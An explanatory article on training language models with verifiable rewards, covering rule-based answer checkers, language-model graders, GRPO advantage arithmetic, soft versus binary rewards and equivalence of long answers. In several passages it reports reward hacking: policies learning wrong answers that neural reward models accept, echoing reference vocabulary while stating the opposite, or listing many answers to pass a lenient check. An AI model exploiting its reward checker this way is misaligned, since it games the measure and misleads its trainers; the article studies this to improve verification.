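# Rewarding language models for answers that match a reference, and training them without one

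## Rewards, reference answers and the problem of checking them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a checking procedure compares each attempt with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, and distinguishes the method from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer.

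The method became popular through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the response, not on the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. They credit such results to hard questions, sufficient computing power and "a reliable verifier". Reliable verifiers are hard to find outside mathematics and programming. A correct answer in medicine or law can be worded in many ways, so a second language model has to compare it with the reference. For other problems nobody has a reference answer, so researchers rely on agreement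 among the model's own answers.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model being trained, and its action is a piece of text. For a problem $x$, the model samples a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same problem can yield different responses on different attempts. Each complete response is called a rollout. Each problem comes with a reference answer $a$, also called the ground truth or label, which the trainers assume is correct. Reference answers are sometimes wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, have wrong reference solutions.

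The reward $r(x, a, y)$ is usually 1 if the answer in $y$ agrees with $a$, and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a,y)\,\big]$$

The outer average is over the problems in the training set $D$, and the inner average is over the rollouts that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces for each problem. With a reward of 0 or 1, $J$ is the policy's accuracy as measured by the checker, which may differ from its true accuracy. Implementations commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from the initial model.

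The checker returns a number and no hint about how to do better, so the algorithm has to proceed by trial. In the plainest version, REINFORCE, it raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its reward. A rollout with reward 0 then has no effect at all, and the updates are noisy, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, point out. The usual remedy is to measure each reward against a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem (64 in the original experiments) and assigns rollout $i$ the advantage

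$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size. All tokens of a rollout share the same advantage, so a wrong turn that the policy later corrects earns the same credit as the step that corrected it. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a separate network about as large as the policy, and GRPO saves that expense.

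Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for one problem and the checker rewards two of them. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, dividing by all eight, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, with two larger positive values balancing six smaller negative ones. Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages depend on this convention.

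If the checker rewards a share $p$ of the group, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for the rewarded rollouts and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the rest. The advantage is larger in magnitude for the rarer outcome. In a group of eight, for example, a single success gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which would leave 0/0. Some implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, instead set the normalised rewards to zero, arguing that such problems are too hard or too easy for the current policy. They normalise over a training batch, but the arithmetic is the same. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the checker's verdicts on that problem. Gupta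 and Joshi say such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes, and one GRPO variant, DAPO, filters them out.

### What a wrong verdict does to the update

A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

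Suppose three of the rollouts in the group of eight were correct, but the checker rejected one because of its notation. With accurate rewards, all three would have had an advantage of +1.29. Instead, the rejected one gets −0.58, and the update makes a correct answer less likely. If the checker rejects all three, all eight rewards are identical and the problem no longer contributes to training. GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi put it, so a false positive gives a wrong rollout a positive advantage and makes it more frequent.

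### One number, many notations

Most RLVR work has used a rule-based checker, a fixed program that compares answers by string or symbolic matching. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, part of the documentation for a training toolkit, describes the usual steps. The program extracts the answer from the response, converts it and the reference to comparable forms, applies a rule of equality, and turns the result into a reward. The rule should be as narrow as possible while still accepting every valid answer. For multiple-choice letters, an exact match is enough. For text, the checker may need to ignore capitalization and punctuation. Decimals need a numerical tolerance, and algebra needs a symbolic engine to show that $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ are the same expression.

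Extraction is easier if the policy puts the answer in a fixed format. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes requiring the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program can find it. *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response for one set of school mathematics problems. Rules take little compute and can also be harder to exploit. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that, in large-scale training, the policy learns to produce wrong answers that these models accept.

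Even a single number can be hard for a rule-based checker to match, because it can be written in many ways. One half may appear as 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 3/6, "one half" or a LaTeX fraction, with or without a full stop after it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction and ran the rewrites through four common checkers. Scored only on the notations each claimed to handle, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two settings of the Math-Verify library accepted the LaTeX form of 1/2 but rejected it when a full stop followed. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures under the library's default setting, which suggests that much of the problem is easy to fix.

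Xin also found a false positive in a checker that allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. The checker rejected answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. A policy that answered 10,001 when the reference was 10,000 would have earned full reward.

These rewrites are artificial, and real responses do not contain them in the same proportions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on actual model responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. They compared the checkers' decisions with GPT-4o's verdicts, which they had validated against human judgments. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers, and on a general-science collection they rejected more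 than 40%. They also rejected correct answers more often when stronger models produced them.

Better string cleaning will not recover every correct answer that is written differently from the reference. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can write a rule for each pair, but applying it requires identifying whether the question concerns an angle or a duration, and other questions will need rules for other conventions.

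### Where matching stops working

With an answer of two sentences the difficulty changes in kind. Take a question in English contract law: a coat in a shop window carries the wrong price tag, a customer insists on paying that price, and the student must decide whether the shop has to sell. Let the reference answer be: "The shop does not have to sell at the marked price. The tag is an invitation to treat, not an offer." (An invitation to treat is an invitation to customers to make offers of their own.)

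One rollout ends with a correct answer: "It can refuse. Putting a price on display asks customers to make offers, and nobody has accepted one yet." Another ends with an answer that gets both points wrong: "The shop does have to sell at the marked price. The tag is an offer, not an invitation to treat." An exact match rejects both. A softer rule could reward word overlap, measured for instance by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. The wrong answer uses the same set of words as the reference and scores 1. The correct answer shares only "price" and "to" with the reference, out of 33 distinct words, and scores 0.06. A policy trained on this reward would learn the reference's vocabulary and could still state the opposite of the law.

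Su and colleagues used Jaccard similarity as a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on free-form mathematics questions. Accuracy was 43.4% before training. It fell to 41.7% with REINFORCE and rose by one to three points with two other algorithms. A cruder rule, which gives 1 if the reference string occurs anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise, raised accuracy to 57.2% with REINFORCE. On questions from many subjects, however, accuracy under that rule fell as the training data grew, from 26.2% with 20,000 examples to 16.9% with 100,000. The experiments do not isolate the cause of the decline, but they suggest that more data is unlikely to compensate for a poor check.

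How often this matters depends on how many questions have answers that rules can match. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues examined, 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single-term numerical answer that rules can check. The questions came from Chinese school mathematics and from college-level examinations in at least 48 subjects, and the shares would differ in other collections. Standard research benchmarks are a poor guide here because their reference answers are much shorter. Reference answers average 1 word in the test set of GSM8K and 1.3 words in that of MATH, two mathematics collections that RLVR studies often use. In the mathematics test questions of Su and colleagues, they average 34 to 54 words, depending on school level.

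Trainers could use only questions whose answers rules can check, but that would discard more than half of the multi-subject material. They could also recast the other questions as multiple choice. That allows exact matching again, but a random guess among four options earns the reward one time in four, regardless of the reasoning before it.

### Three cases

A trainer's options therefore depend on the reference answer, which the subject of the question only roughly predicts. A civil-engineering question in the multi-subject collection has the reference "2.67; 1.73", two safety factors for a retaining wall. A program can match that pair once someone has written a rule for lists and rounding. For references like this, a rule-based checker is usually the right tool because it is fast, gives the same result every time and seldom accepts a wrong answer.

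A philosophy question in the same collection asks what view Laozi expresses in a passage of the *Tao Te Ching*, and the reference is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". Checking an answer to this question requires establishing semantic equivalence, which means that two answers mean the same thing as far as the question requires, whatever their wording. No list of string rules can do that. A grader, which is a language model given the problem, the policy's answer and the reference, can try to judge whether the two answers agree. The grader doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because the reference contains the solution.

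An unlabelled problem has no reference answer, perhaps because experts are too expensive or because nobody has solved it, so neither a program nor a grader can check the policy's answer against one. The answer is still either correct or incorrect, but this is not observed during training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that the reward must be constructed from something else, such as agreement among several sampled answers. Sampling, scoring and updating work as before, but a high reward no longer means that the answer has been compared with a correct one.

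## How a grader compares an answer with a reference and returns a reward

A grader outputs its verdict as text, and a program turns that text into the reward. Designs differ in how much of the response the grader receives, whether it reasons before giving its verdict, and how the program converts the verdict into a number. One of the simplest graders, from Su and colleagues, reads one line of the response and outputs one word.

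### What the grader reads

A rollout can contain hundreds of words of reasoning before it reaches an answer. The grader in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a training report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives the response unedited. Su and colleagues give the grader only the last non-empty line. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first extracts a short final answer, which the policy has to put in a box or introduce with a phrase such as "the solution is:".

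Giving the grader the whole response means every verdict takes more compute, and the response may contain several candidate answers. Extracting the answer first avoids both problems but requires the policy to follow the format, so Ma and colleagues give a reward of −0.5 to any response from which they cannot extract an answer. NVIDIA recommends separating extraction from comparison so that trainers can distinguish a missing answer from a wrong one.

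Su and colleagues impose no format, so they don't have to design patterns, but the last line of a response may hold only part of the answer. For the question about the coat with the wrong price tag, a response might explain on one line that the tag is an invitation to treat and end on the next with "So the shop can refuse." The grader would receive only the second line, while the reference contains both points. Training should therefore favour responses that put the complete answer on the last line.

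### What the prompt asks

Su and colleagues prompt the grader to decide whether the final answer in an incomplete solution matches the reference answer. They tell it that the reference may be an option letter, a number, an expression or a list of answers, and may be in a different language from the response. The grader must output YES if the two match exactly, and NO if they do not or if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, without an explanation.

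The grader evidently applies "match exactly" to the content of the answer rather than its wording, since it accepts many free-form answers that string matching rejects. Other prompts are more explicit. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) describes a grader for scientific questions whose prompt instructs it to determine first whether the question requires an exact match or allows equivalent answers. If the grader is uncertain whether two mathematical expressions are equal, it should test them numerically at several points. It should ignore errors in the reasoning and compare only the final answers.

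Under the same prompt, the grader must not solve the problem itself and must treat the reference as always correct. Su and colleagues argue that without a reference, judging a response is as hard as finding its first mistake. Because the grader trusts the reference, a wrong one leads it to reject correct answers.

### Three paraphrases

The reference for the coat question makes two points: the shop does not have to sell, and the tag is an invitation to treat. Suppose three rollouts end as follows:

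1. "No. By displaying the coat the shop invites offers, and it is free to turn this one down."
2. "The customer makes the offer at the till, so the shop may decline it."
3. "The shop may refuse, because the tag is an offer that it can withdraw until the customer pays."

The first two answers agree with the reference, although neither uses the term "invitation to treat". The third reaches the right decision for the wrong reason, because it calls the tag an offer. A grader that compared only the decisions would accept it. The prompt does not specify whether the legal reason is part of the answer, so the grader has to infer this from the question and the reference.

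Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the grader gives YES a probability of 0.97 for the first answer, 0.94 for the second, 0.40 for the third, and 0.01 for a fourth that gets both points wrong. In each case, NO has the remaining probability.

### Binary and soft rewards

Write $y^T$ for the last line of the response, $\pi_\phi$ for the grader and $c$ for the verdict it outputs. The binary reward is 1 if the verdict is YES and 0 otherwise:

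$$r(x,a,y) = \mathbb{1}(c = \text{YES}), \qquad c \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, a, y^T)$$

The soft reward uses the probability of the verdict as well:

$$r(x,a,y) = \begin{cases} \pi_\phi(\text{YES} \mid x,a,y^T) & \text{if } c = \text{YES} \\ 1 - \pi_\phi(\text{NO} \mid x,a,y^T) & \text{if } c = \text{NO} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Su and colleagues write the two verdicts as 1 and 0 in their equations and as YES and NO in the prompt. If the probabilities of YES and NO sum to 1, the first two cases both equal the probability of YES. The last case applies when the grader outputs something other than YES or NO.

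In the binary formula, the grader samples its verdict, so the third answer earns a reward of 1 in 40% of gradings and 0 in the rest. Its soft reward is always 0.40, the average of the binary reward over many gradings. The soft reward removes the randomness of sampling the verdict but doesn't make the grader more accurate. If the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the third answer's binary reward is always 0 and no longer reflects the grader's uncertainty.

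Using a token's probability as a score predates this work. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model that judges whether a solution is correct without seeing a reference answer, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also derives its reward without a reference, from the scores of the "Yes" and "No" tokens. In both cases the score reflects the model's confidence that a solution is right. When the model has a reference, the score reflects its confidence on the narrower question of whether two answers agree.

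### Normalisation and the KL penalty

Su and colleagues next normalise the rewards over the training batch. For a small illustration, take the four rollouts above as the whole batch:

| Rollout | Probability of YES | Soft reward, normalised | Binary reward, normalised, if the grader rejects the third answer | Binary reward, normalised, if it accepts the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paraphrase | 0.97 | +0.98 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
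| Second paraphrase | 0.94 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Right decision, wrong reason | 0.40 | −0.45 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Both points wrong | 0.01 | −1.43 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

With soft rewards, the update makes the third answer somewhat less likely and the fourth much less likely. With binary rewards, the update to the third answer depends on the draw, and an unlucky draw gives it the same positive weight as the correct answers.

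When every rollout for a problem is wrong, a model trained using GRPO with binary rewards learns nothing from that problem, but soft rewards can still update the model. Suppose four wrong answers in a group get soft rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Their standard deviation is only about 0.009, so the fourth gets a normalised reward of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values that binary rewards would give one correct answer and three wrong ones. A difference of two percentage points in the grader's confidence, which may be noise, therefore has the same effect as a correct answer. The problem is smaller for Su and colleagues because they normalise across a batch, which usually contains rollouts for many problems and has a larger standard deviation.

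After normalising, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde r \leftarrow \tilde r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training has made a response about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.1. This is small compared with normalised rewards of around 1, but it grows as the policy moves further from the initial model. Su and colleagues include the penalty to limit the effect of bias in the grader, since a policy that stays close to the initial model can adapt less to the grader's mistakes.

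### Training a small grader on a large model's verdicts

The simplest grader is an existing model with a suitable prompt, but its size matters. On the mathematics questions, a policy trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, as the grader reached 62.7%. With an unmodified 7B model as the grader, it reached 58.8%, only slightly more than the 57.2% achieved by the string rule with the same algorithm.

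A large grader takes a lot of memory and compute because it has to run throughout training. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists the need to keep the grader in memory as a practical drawback of the approach. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 144 gigabytes for a 72B model and 14 gigabytes for a 7B model.

Su and colleagues therefore distilled the large grader into a small one by training the small model to reproduce the large model's outputs. They first trained a 7B policy by reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from the mathematics collection and 20,000 from the multi-subject collection. The policy produced four responses to each question, and the 72B model graded every response. This yielded 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, a response and a verdict. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts.

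The examples come from a policy that was improving as it produced them, and include weak early responses, better late ones and various formatting faults. This mix is closer to the responses a grader receives in use than a fixed model's output would be. Su and colleagues suggest that it makes the small grader more robust, though they do not compare it with a grader trained on a fixed model's responses. They excluded the 40,000 questions from the later experiments.

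No human labelled any of the verdicts, so the small grader learns the large model's systematic errors along with its skill. Experts contributed only through the reference answers.

### What training with the grader achieved

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection. One of the training algorithms, RLOO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. With RLOO, the policy scored 63.0% on mathematics when trained with the distilled grader, 61.6% with the 72B model as grader, and 58.5% with the string rule. The small grader was therefore at least as useful as the 72B model it was distilled from.

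Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers raised its mathematics accuracy only from 43.4% to 45.7%. The references contain no worked reasoning for it to imitate, but reinforcement learning lets it find its own.

On the multi-subject questions, the results depended on the form of the reward and on the algorithm (accuracy in per cent):

| Algorithm | String rule | 7B grader, binary | 7B grader, soft | 72B grader, binary | 72B grader, soft |
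|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |

Both graders beat the rule under all three algorithms. Soft rewards beat binary ones under REINFORCE and RLOO but not under REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE. On mathematics, the two rewards never differed by more than one point with either grader. Su and colleagues attribute this to the grader's confidence. If the grader is nearly certain whether two mathematical answers match, the probability of YES is close to 0 or 1 and the two rewards are almost the same. On the other subjects the grader is less certain, so the soft reward carries more information. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for REINFORCE++, where soft rewards brought no gain on the same questions.

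Some of these differences are too small to interpret. With 6,000 questions in the multi-subject test, the sampling error of a difference between two policies is a little under one point, and variation between training runs adds to it. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that two reinforcement-learning runs can sometimes differ by as much as 10 points, though on other models and benchmarks. The advantage of a grader over the rule appears in every comparison and is fairly secure, but the ranking of soft and binary rewards is much less certain.

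The gap between the policies trained with the grader and with the string rule widened with more data. Under RLOO with binary rewards, the grader's policy improved its multi-subject accuracy from 30.8% with 20,000 training questions to 35.0% with 100,000, by which point the rule's policy had fallen to 16.9%. On mathematics, the grader's policy improved from 63.4% to 65.0%, while the rule's policy rose to 63.1% at 60,000 questions and then fell to 51.7% at 100,000.

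The small grader also worked on questions unlike those it was trained on. On NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, two datasets not used to train it, policies trained with the grader reached 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule.

### The same model as teacher and examiner

Su and colleagues measured accuracy with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was also used to train the small grader. If the 72B model wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the small grader probably accepts it too. Training a policy with the small grader then makes such answers more frequent, and the evaluation counts them as correct. This raises the measured accuracy of those policies but not of the policies trained with the string rule.

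The rule searches the whole response, whereas the evaluation looks only at the last line. A policy that learned to mention many possible answers would therefore do well in training and badly in the evaluation. This mismatch may also explain part of the rule's decline, but the published results do not show how much.

To support their evaluation, Su and colleagues compared the 72B model's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from a different family. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.864 on mathematics and 0.881 on the multi-subject questions. Taking a majority vote over ten verdicts from the 72B model changed these figures by less than 0.01, so they used a single verdict.

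If both models accept 30% of answers, they would agree on 58% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 means they actually agree on about 95%. An error rate of about 5% could not easily produce an 18-point gap between grader and rule at 100,000 questions, but it could produce a gap of two or three points between two graders. Even the large gap is open to some doubt, because Su and colleagues break the agreement down by school level and not by how the answering model was trained. We therefore cannot tell whether GPT-4o would agree as often about answers from a policy trained against the 72B model's judgment.

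As a grader, the 72B model provided a useful reward even though it answered only 22.6% of the multi-subject questions correctly itself, because the reference supplied the knowledge it lacked. Policies trained on its verdicts scored above 30%. Some of that gain comes from practice with this kind of question, since fine-tuning on the reference answers alone brought the 7B model to 23.1%.

### Reasoning before the verdict

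Su and colleagues leave open whether a grader needs to reason when it only compares two conclusions. Two reports from industry suggest that reasoning helps considerably on difficult comparisons.

Moonshot AI trained two graders for mathematics on about 800,000 examples each. One had a value head, an output layer that returns a single number instead of text. The other reasoned step by step in text and then gave its verdict in JSON, a structured format that programs can read reliably. In manual spot checks, the first was right in about 84.4% of cases and the second in 98.5%. *Kimi k1.5* reports using the second for reinforcement learning. The graders differed in both output type and whether they reasoned, so one that wrote a one-word verdict without reasoning might have scored anywhere between the two.

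ByteDance's comparison comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning. Its Seed-Verifier takes the question, the reference and the policy's answer and returns YES or NO. The Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes a detailed analysis first, and ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning, treating each verdict as a problem with a known answer. On 456 cases with human labels, the Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and the Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. These results exaggerate the difference because ByteDance chose cases that the Seed-Verifier could not judge consistently. On the graders' training examples, their accuracies were above 98% and 99%, respectively.

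In one example from the report, the Seed-Verifier sometimes returned YES and sometimes NO when comparing $2^{19}$ with 524288, which are equal. A model can multiply out the power if it writes before giving its verdict, but not if its first token has to be the verdict. Similarly, on the contract question, a grader that first lists the reference's two points and checks each one is more likely to detect that the third answer calls the tag an offer. For references of several paragraphs, this point-by-point checking becomes a separate method, which splits both texts into claims.

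Reasoning before each verdict takes more compute because the grader generates more text. *Seed1.5-Thinking* mentions significant GPU consumption but gives no figure. For example, a training step with 256 problems and 16 rollouts for each needs 4,096 verdicts. That takes about 4,096 output tokens if each verdict is one word, and about two million if the grader also writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time. Both kinds of grader must also read the question and the answers.

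Reasoning also makes the soft reward less informative. Once the grader has written "so the answers agree", the probability of YES will usually be close to 1, even if it was much lower before the reasoning. Getting intermediate scores then requires generating several separate analyses of the same answer and using the share of positive verdicts as the reward. *Generative Verifiers* reports further gains from majority voting over such analyses, though each additional analysis takes more compute.

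### A small grader that reasons

Ma and colleagues considered Gemini 2.0, a large Google model, too expensive to run during reinforcement learning, so they used its candidate answers and verdicts to train a grader with only 1.5 billion parameters. This grader receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and it still writes a short analysis before concluding true or false.

In these examples, the grader succeeded where a rule-based checker failed. For a physics question with the reference "4.9 J", the policy answered "4.9 N·m", which is the same amount of work in another unit. For a chemistry question with the reference "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", the policy wrote a full sentence that named the two substances and gave the second value as 26.32.

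An accepted answer receives a reward of 1 minus a length penalty. The penalty is 0.05 for each unit by which the answer's length differs from the reference's, up to 0.5. A correct answer that is much longer than the reference can therefore receive half the reward of one that matches its length. For the contract question, this would push the policy towards answers about as long as the reference, whether or not extra words were useful.

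Ma and colleagues compared the two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini, which was also the small grader's teacher model, had judged correct. The small grader accepted 78.7% and the rule-based checker 22.2%. The test doesn't measure false positives, since a grader that accepted every answer would have scored 100%.

The two checkers differed much less in their effect on training than in their acceptance rates. Ma and colleagues trained a 4B model for 120 steps with each checker. The policy trained with the grader scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1% for the policy trained with the rule. The scores were 39.4% against 37.9% on GPQA and 30.5% against 30.1% on SuperGPQA. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so scoring them doesn't require a grader to judge free-form answers, which avoids the circularity in Su and colleagues' evaluation. The policy trained with the rule stopped improving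 on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps, while the policy trained with the grader was still improving at 120.

A gain of up to two points is small compared with the 10 points that Su and colleagues report on WebInstruct, the collection from which Ma and colleagues also drew their questions. The experiments differ in the policy, the length of training and the baseline rule. They also differ in their tests. Multiple-choice benchmarks measure whether the policy knows more or reasons better, whereas a free-form test also rewards it for stating its answer in a form that the grader accepts. The 10-point gain probably comes partly from better knowledge or reasoning and partly from stating answers in such a form.

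### Configurable graders

OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service for evaluating and fine-tuning models, describes several types of grader that trainers can configure instead of building their own. A string check returns 0 or 1. A text-similarity grader measures overlap with the reference. A Python grader runs the user's own program, and a score-model grader sends a prompt to a language model and reads a number from its reply. A multigrader combines the others with a formula, for example by averaging a strict check of an email address with a lenient comparison of a name.

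In a score-model grader, the user writes a prompt with placeholders, and the service fills in the reference and the response for each example. The grading model returns a number and a list of reasoning steps. The service clips the number to the chosen range and replaces anything that is not a number with 0.

With such a score, 0.5 means that the answer is partly right, whereas a soft reward of 0.5 means that the grader cannot tell whether it is right. OpenAI's sample prompt gives 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, 0.5 if the two are somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. This prompt would work badly for the contract question. Read literally, it gives 0.5 to both correct paraphrases and very likely to the third answer as well, so the update could not distinguish between them. A better prompt would give 1 to any answer that makes both points of the reference, whatever its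 wording.

OpenAI advises users to test a grader on answers that human experts have already ranked, and to prefer gradual scores to pass-or-fail ones. It is now phasing out these graders, along with the evaluation and fine-tuning services they support.

### Current practice

The Chinese company StepFun reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that it uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model graders for science and mathematics. In a comparison over 450 training steps on an internal model, the model graders beat the Math-Verify library by an average of 2.0%. Ma and colleagues found a similar advantage over Math-Verify on MMLU-Pro.

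StepFun's experience with partial credit conflicts with OpenAI's advice. For research reports, its grader checks each response against a list of criteria and returns one of three verdicts: satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often did not match experts' preferences, and a gradual score helps only if its intermediate values are reliable. StepFun therefore converts the three verdicts into binary rewards, and reports a clearer signal and faster convergence as a result.

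Rules and graders can also work in sequence. NVIDIA's toolkit includes a mathematics checker that first applies the Math-Verify library and can then fall back on a language model. The rules seldom accept a wrong mathematical answer, so only the answers they reject need to go to the language model, which takes more compute. With a reference like the one in the contract case, the rules would reject nearly every answer and leave it to the grader.

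## Judging whether long answers mean the same

A short reference usually gives a grader one point to check. A longer reference contains several, and an answer can agree with most of them and still be wrong. It can omit a required point, add a false one, or contradict itself by giving the correct rule in one paragraph and its opposite in the next. It can also reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways this happens in mathematics. In some solutions, an unsound method gives the correct number by coincidence. In others, the correct expression appears after a few confused lines, without a derivation.

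Small grading errors accumulate over a long answer. If a grader judges each claim correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all the claims in a 20-claim answer correctly only 67% of the time. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long responses and found that their performance varied with the position of the error and the length of the response.

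### Entailment in one direction or both

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Two answers are equivalent if each entails the other. For a problem $x$, a reference $a$ and an answer $y$:

$$y \equiv_x a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y \models_x a \ \text{ and } \ a \models_x y$$

If $y$ does not entail $a$, the answer has omitted something or got it wrong. If $a$ does not entail $y$, the answer contains something the reference does not support. The subscript means that the question counts as context. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring, where "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are the same answer, although the phrases differ in meaning.

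For many questions, a model's answer must contain the information in the reference, but it can also contain more. For example, when asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a model answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". The reference was just "HIV/AIDS", but human raters accepted the longer answer. Bulian and colleagues therefore define a good answer as one that keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. In a manually checked sample of model answers, *CFMatch* (2024) found that 52.4% were correct but contained more information than the reference.

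Sometimes it matters only whether the reference entails the answer. If a question asks for one reason why a shop may refuse a sale and the reference lists three, an answer that gives one of them is correct, even though it does not entail the reference.

A grader that accepts additions needs to exclude false ones. The annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) count an answer as equivalent if it conveys the meaning of the reference "regardless of additional details". Read literally, this allows false details too. The definition from Bulian and colleagues excludes misleading details, but if the reference doesn't cover a detail, the grader needs outside knowledge to judge it. A one-directional test also doesn't rule out answers that contradict themselves. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so an answer that asserts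 both a rule and its negation formally entails any reference.

### Three answers to the contract question

Let the reference for the question about the wrongly priced coat now make three claims: "The shop does not have to sell at the marked price. The tag is an invitation to treat. The customer makes the offer to the shop." Three rollouts answer as follows:

- A: "It can insist on more money. Displaying a price only asks people for offers. The offer itself comes from the buyer."
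- B: "The shop does not have to sell at the marked price. The tag is an invitation to treat. The shop makes the offer to the customer."
- C: "The shop does not have to sell at the marked price. The tag is an invitation to treat. The customer makes the offer to the shop. A contract for a coat must be in writing."

Answer A paraphrases all three claims in the reference. B repeats two and contradicts the third. C repeats all three and adds a statement that is false in English law. A and the reference therefore entail each other. C entails the reference, but the reference does not entail C. Neither B nor the reference entails the other.

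### One verdict on the whole answer

A single-verdict grader accepts or rejects the whole answer. If its prompt requires equivalence, only A passes. If the prompt requires only that the answer contain the reference's points, C also passes. B fails under both prompts, so it receives the same reward as an answer with nothing right in it.
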